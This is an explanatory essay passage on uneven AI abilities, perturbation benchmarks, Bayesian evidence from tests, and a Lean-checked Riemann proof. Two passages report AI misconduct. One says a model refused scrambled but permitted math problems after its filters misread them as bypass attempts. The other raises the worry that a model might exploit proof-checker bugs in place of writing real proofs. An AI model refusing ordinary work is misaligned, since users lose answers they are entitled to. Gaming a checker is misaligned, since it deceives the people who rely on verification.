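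Results are also uneven within a single field of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents had succeeded at 79% of the tasks its researchers gave them in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those in writing code that serves models to users. Code is supposed to suit this training, but it is much easier to test whether a function returns the right value than whether a large serving system will run quickly and reliably. That may explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have chosen harder ones in one category. Without human success rates for the same tasks, we can't tell whether the agents' order of difficulty differs from the researchers'.

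The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest a different explanation. Language models learn mainly from text and reason in text. If a model has misjudged where an object is, a longer chain of thought will mostly build on that mistake, whereas a person who is unsure can look at the picture again. This would explain why extra reasoning helped only a little, but not the 27% of errors that had nothing to do with vision.

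Some errors on easy problems may come from the way text is divided into pieces, as with the miscounted r's in "strawberry". This division may also have contributed to the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, since 11 is more than 9 if a model compares only the pieces after the decimal point. But version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.9, so a model could also have given that answer by following common patterns in text. GPT-4 could spell almost any word correctly, so a model can use the letters inside a piece if it writes them out.

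Mitchell suggests that the cause is a difference in how people and models learn. People explore the world through their bodies and act on it out of curiosity, while a network passively predicts the next piece of text. This could explain why models fail at questions about space and objects, which toddlers begin to learn about by moving around. It explains the kiwi problem less well, because that problem consists entirely of words.

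These explanations could all be partly right, but they imply different remedies. If gaps in the training data cause most of the errors on easy questions, adding examples should remove those errors one skill at a time. If the cause is that models reason in text, errors on visual tasks should persist until developers change how models take in images, however many examples they add.

### Are people jagged too?

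A defender of the models can object that whether abilities look jagged depends on whose scale of difficulty we use. Counting mugs is easy for people because they have had eyes and years of practice, while multiplying 347 by 892 is easy for a calculator. If we judged difficulty by what is easy for a calculator, people would look jagged too, because they can write novels but struggle with multiplication. On this view, people's abilities look even only because people decide what counts as easy.

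The objection is right that the definition depends on human judgments of difficulty. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of tasks that are "seemingly similar in difficulty", and the tasks can only have seemed similar to people. Kelly and colleagues explicitly chose questions that people find easy and would be shocked to see a model miss. A test built this way could hardly have shown that people's abilities were uneven and the model's were not.

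Mitchell's essay contains a possible reply. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She gives no data, but research has long supported the claim about people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later studies found the same pattern across all kinds of mental tests. If human abilities are correlated in this way, they are even in a sense that doesn't depend on who sets the scale of difficulty.

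However, models' scores on different tasks also rise and fall together. A company's new flagship usually beats its predecessor in mathematics, programming and reading, and small models trail large ones at almost everything. Part of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different sizes. Even so, it shows that Mitchell's contrast is too strong if it means that you can't predict anything about one ability from another.

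Correlation is also the wrong test of evenness. Some invented scores show why:

| | Olympiad problems | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5% | 93% |
| Person B | 15% | 97% |
| Model A | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% |

Among the people, the one who is better at olympiad problems is also better at counting, and the same is true of the models. But Model B counts worse than Person A, even though someone who had met only people would expect anything that solves 90% of olympiad problems to count almost perfectly. The two skills can be strongly correlated within each group, while the relationship in one group leads to wrong predictions about the other.

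Mitchell makes a stronger point about exams. Bar exams are designed for candidates who haven't memorised a large part of the internet. For people, a good mark predicts other abilities that a lawyer needs, but that link need not hold for a model with the same mark. Schools and employers rely on many such links, and the argument that people set the scale doesn't make them any more reliable for models.

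Some failures can also be judged without using people as the standard. A board that is one move from being solved is easier than a scrambled one by any standard, because solving the scrambled board includes solving the easy one as its last step. Yet Bhatia's network could solve the scrambled board but not the one that was a move from solved. Similarly, a model that answers a question correctly once and wrongly the next time has fallen short of its own earlier performance, regardless of how easy people find the question.

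People sometimes fail like this. A pianist who has memorised a piece may be unable to play the last bars without starting from the beginning. But the pianist can open the score and read those bars. Similarly, a person with a nearly solved puzzle knows that the aim is to put the tiles in order, so they can see which one to move. Bhatia's network had learned which moves tend to follow which, and nothing in its training required it to represent the aim separately from the moves.

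## When can a model's reasoning be trusted on unfamiliar problems?

If a friend decodes a message in rot-13, you would expect them to manage rot-12 too. McCoy and colleagues point out that this assumes the friend knows the general method. The same inference would have been wrong for GPT-4, which did well on only a few common shifts.

People often rely on such inferences, because nobody can test anyone on everything. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, then licenses them to drive on roads neither has seen. How safe this is depends on what besides skill could explain the good driving during the test.

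### What are ten right answers worth?

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that a person or model either has a general procedure that never fails or uses shortcuts that get 98% of familiar items right. Before any test, you consider these equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n right answers in a row, the probability of the general procedure is

1 ÷ (1 + sⁿ)

where s is the share of items that the shortcuts get right. Ten right answers on familiar items give 1 ÷ (1 + 0.98¹⁰), or about 55%. You have learned very little, since the shortcuts would pass all ten items 82% of the time. It would take 228 right answers in a row to reach 99%.

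If you vary the items, using rarer shifts and messages made of nonsense words, the shortcuts might get only 40% of them right. Five right answers would then put the probability that the model is reasoning at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4⁵), or about 99%, which is stronger evidence than 200 familiar items provide.

The result also depends on the starting odds:

| Probability of a general procedure before the test | After ten familiar items | After five varied items |
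|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 99% |
| 5% | 6% | 84% |

Hardly anyone has memorised enough rot-13 to decode a message without counting letters, so you can start near the top row with your friend. Most of your confidence comes from what you already knew about people, and the decoded message adds almost nothing to it. A language model, however, may have seen thousands of rot-13 messages in training, so it could plausibly decode one without a method that works for other shifts. For a model, you might start near the bottom row, where ten familiar successes leave you almost as doubtful as before.

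Starting odds can be too high for people and too low for models. Teachers set problems with new numbers because some pupils memorise the worked examples, and the adults who called 798 odd knew the rule for even numbers. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts that GPT-4 could not, so the odds should depend on the model and the task.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent and that a general procedure never fails. Real tests often violate these assumptions. If all five items vary in the same way, a shortcut that handles one may handle them all. Five right answers are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of a general procedure is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%. If a general procedure fails on 1% of items, four right answers and one wrong one on the varied items leave its probability at about 38%. An examiner who attributes a person's one mistake to carelessness should allow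 a model the same explanation, and should probably give both of them a few more items.

### How well do models handle altered problems?

Mirzadeh and colleagues used varied items on a large scale in 2024 in GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in problems from a well-known collection of school mathematics. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, reports that models' accuracy differed by up to 15% between the original and altered problems. Adding an irrelevant clause, like the one about small kiwis, reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Other tests of that period found similar weaknesses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes one in which reordering the premises cut accuracy on deductive problems by over 30%, although the order makes no logical difference.

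These results are now mostly out of date. Kutakh gave 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model that was not among the strongest even then. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. It solved 18 problems only in their original form and five only in their altered form.

The retest changed only names and numbers, so it doesn't show whether irrelevant clauses still mislead models. GSM-Symbolic had also been public for some time, so Anthropic's training data may have included it, and the varied problems may no longer have been unfamiliar.

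Nobody outside the companies that build leading models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. Rot-13 turns ABCD into NOPQ, and a rotation moves the first letter to the end, turning ABCD into BCDA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

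Zhao and colleagues trained models to apply pairs of operations to strings of letters. The models were right every time on pairs from the training data. But when models were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice, they got 0.01% right. They wrote the correct intermediate string but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because they continued with a pair from their training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

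A person who could do the other three pairs would surely manage the fourth, though Zhao and colleagues tested no people. But their models had seen only these strings, so little in their training would have taught them that operations can combine freely. The models learned the missing kind quickly once examples of it were added, even at only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

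They support their account with a theorem. In simplified form, it is

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test differs from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). This gives only an upper limit. When Δ is 1, the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, and every model stays below that, including one that never makes a mistake. So the theorem allows a model to fail far from its training data but doesn't predict that it will. The case for failure rests on the experiments with small models.

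Tests of leading models in 2026 are more favourable. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words or mixed in a second problem letter by letter. The prompt explained how to undo the disguise wherever this wasn't obvious. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, losing up to 54% of their accuracy on average and all of it on some disguises.

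Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal isn't evidence of bad reasoning, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer.

Even the strong models had odd weaknesses. Gemini scored 99% on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The test may understate what some models can do, because it counted answers that ran out of space as wrong. But the underlying problems were public, so a model that recovered half the text might have recognised the rest. The results mostly show that leading models can cope with problems presented in an unfamiliar way, which is easier than coping with unfamiliar problems.

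A harder kind of alteration makes the familiar answer wrong. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) used competition problems with an added premise that contradicted the rest, so the right response was to point out that no solution exists. The small model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never did this in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ran out of space on 79% of its attempts. People overlook false premises too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. It's hard to say how much the models differ from people without testing people on the same problems.

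### What do the new proofs show?

All these tests used problems that someone had already solved. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with new results by its models, which had worked for an average of three hours on each. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

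No model could have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. Models can therefore do more than repeat solutions they have seen. The proof also limits what we can conclude from the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which small models failed at new combinations of familiar operations. A proof in number theory is largely a new combination of known results, and Claude helped produce one that people had failed to find for more than 160 years.

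The proofs are weaker evidence of the models' reliability. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof-checking program can discard the failures. Its published list of proofs would look as impressive as that of a system that always succeeds. People also contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's account that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

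We also can't tell from the proofs whether the models used general procedures or an enormous stock of shortcuts, but we don't need to know this to trust the theorem. If someone tells you that 8,633 is 89 × 97, you can check it by multiplying the two numbers, whether they found the factors by a method or by guessing.

A machine-checked proof works in the same way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Alpöge wrote his 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language for this purpose. The result of Lean's check does not depend on who wrote the lines or how plausible they look. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that this is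 a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument is convincing.

### What can still go wrong with a checked proof?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof met four conditions:

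1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

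The third condition is easy to overlook. About 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, but Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed it did.

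The fourth condition matters because a checker is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but wrote a new checker in response. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

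Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the essay Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a reasonable standard for understanding, and the Riemann proof falls well short of it, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But it is a much weaker reason to doubt a verified result, because anyone with a computer can repeat Lean's check, which isn't possible with most authorities.

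Trusting a theorem also doesn't justify trusting the model that proved it. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code, had a sign error, and Xena reports that they were retracted.

### What if there is no proof checker?

For most questions, a computer can't check the answer this completely, so the user has to rely on weaker reasons for trust.

Varied test items give some of the best evidence that a model's reasoning can be trusted on unfamiliar problems. If a model answers all n test problems correctly, you can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so 300 right answers put it below about 1%. This holds only for problems of the kind you tested. For other kinds, you have to argue that no shortcut would have passed such a varied test, as in the Bayesian example. The items should therefore differ in as many ways as the real problems will, and some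 should have no solution.

Repeating the same question can expose a guess, because a model that is guessing will often change its answer. Agreement between runs is less informative, since a model can make the same mistake every time. On one of Kutakh's problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about 162 in every version, whether it reasoned in words or wrote code. The official answer was 342. A faulty answer key could also explain the mismatch, but another run would not have helped in either case.

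A second model may share the first one's errors, so its approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Its objections can be more useful, because people can check them one at a time. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a 940-page draft appeared online in which a human mathematician also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours. If the same models had found no problems, that would not have shown that the draft was correct.

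Running code removes mistakes in calculation but not in setting up the problem. In one of Kutakh's questions, Mike has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length, and a page takes him six minutes. The question is how many hours he spends writing each week. He writes 30 pages, which takes three hours. When the model wrote and ran code one step at a time, it answered six hours in all eight attempts at the original problem. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had apparently counted the letters Mike receives as well as the ones he writes. When it reasoned in words, it got every version of the problem right.

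Across all 1,000 problems, changing the names and numbers turned 31 right answers into wrong ones when the model wrote a single program, compared with 18 when it reasoned in words. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that writing code helps a model interpret an altered problem.

How well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy can vary with the kind of problem. In tests by Zenn and Geiping, the probability a model assigned to its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones better where the model was already accurate. If stated confidence follows the same pattern, it will be least informative on the unfamiliar problems where users most need it.

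The last of these grounds is the chain of thought. A reader can treat it as an argument and check whether each step follows. If every step is sound, so is the conclusion, even if the model reached it by some other route. It is much riskier to treat the chain of thought as a record of how the model works and infer from good steps that the model will do well on the next problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to perform two operations in one order and tested them on the opposite order. The operations were moving letters along the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end, which give the same result in either order. The models' answers were always right, but their written steps were always wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work which found that language models often reach correct answers through incorrect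 reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may also be less reasoning to read in future.

### Can anyone forecast which problems a model will get right?

A model's average score on a test gives the same forecast for every question. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to do better by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as reasoning and various kinds of knowledge, and automated the ratings. They used the ratings and the past results of 15 models to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These predictions were better than ones based directly on the question's text, especially for tasks and tests the predictor had not seen.

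A user with an unfamiliar problem needs this kind of forecast, but it can only account for demands that someone thought to rate. A sliding puzzle one move from being solved would presumably get a low rating on every scale, yet Bhatia's network failed it.

Ishraq and colleagues predicted from a model's internal activity whether its correct answer to a competition problem would survive changes to the problem, including the contradictory premises. They used the activity from before the model wrote anything to estimate how long a reference model would need to reason about the problem. If the estimate was short, they predicted that the answer would survive. They were right in 28 of 34 cases. They would have been right in 18 by always making the same prediction for a given model, and in 24 by judging from the problem's length.

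The researchers had looked at those 34 cases before deciding that shorter reasoning was a good sign, so the result overstates how well the method works. On two sets of hidden cases, the method beat the constant predictions by only one case out of 14 in the first set and two out of 21 in the second.

The relationship reversed on a different collection of problems. Ishraq and colleagues measured how often the method ranked a problem whose answer survived above one whose answer didn't. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.35, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute most of the reversal to one type of alteration, which the makers of the second collection had applied more often to easy problems. A user who trusted the method after its first success would have made the same mistake as someone who expected GPT-4 to decode rot-12.

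### Work that nobody can check quickly

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model will plan a company's strategy or judge whether a new law will work. In terms of the Bayesian example, even a very hard theorem may be a familiar item for a model trained on checkable problems.

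In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, where they test them. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only come up with hypotheses, and they think that having other software do the testing confirms this.

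This is too strong as a claim about what models can do, since reasoning models now catch many of their own mistakes, but it describes well where trust in the Riemann proof comes from. Claude helped with the discovery, and Lean supplied the justification. The justification for a business plan may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun events with a different plan for comparison.

People face the same problem with human advisers. A client can't check a lawyer's strategy before the trial, but knows that the lawyer has passed exams, handled similar cases and has a reputation to lose. Exam results are weaker evidence about a model, so users have to rely more on its record on similar cases, and they can only do that if someone has kept one.

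Part of an open-ended task can usually be checked. If a model drafts a legal strategy, a legal assistant can confirm that the cases it cites exist and were decided as it describes, and can check the damages in a spreadsheet. But a lawyer still has to assess independently whether the arguments will persuade the particular judge, which may take nearly as long as writing the strategy without the model.
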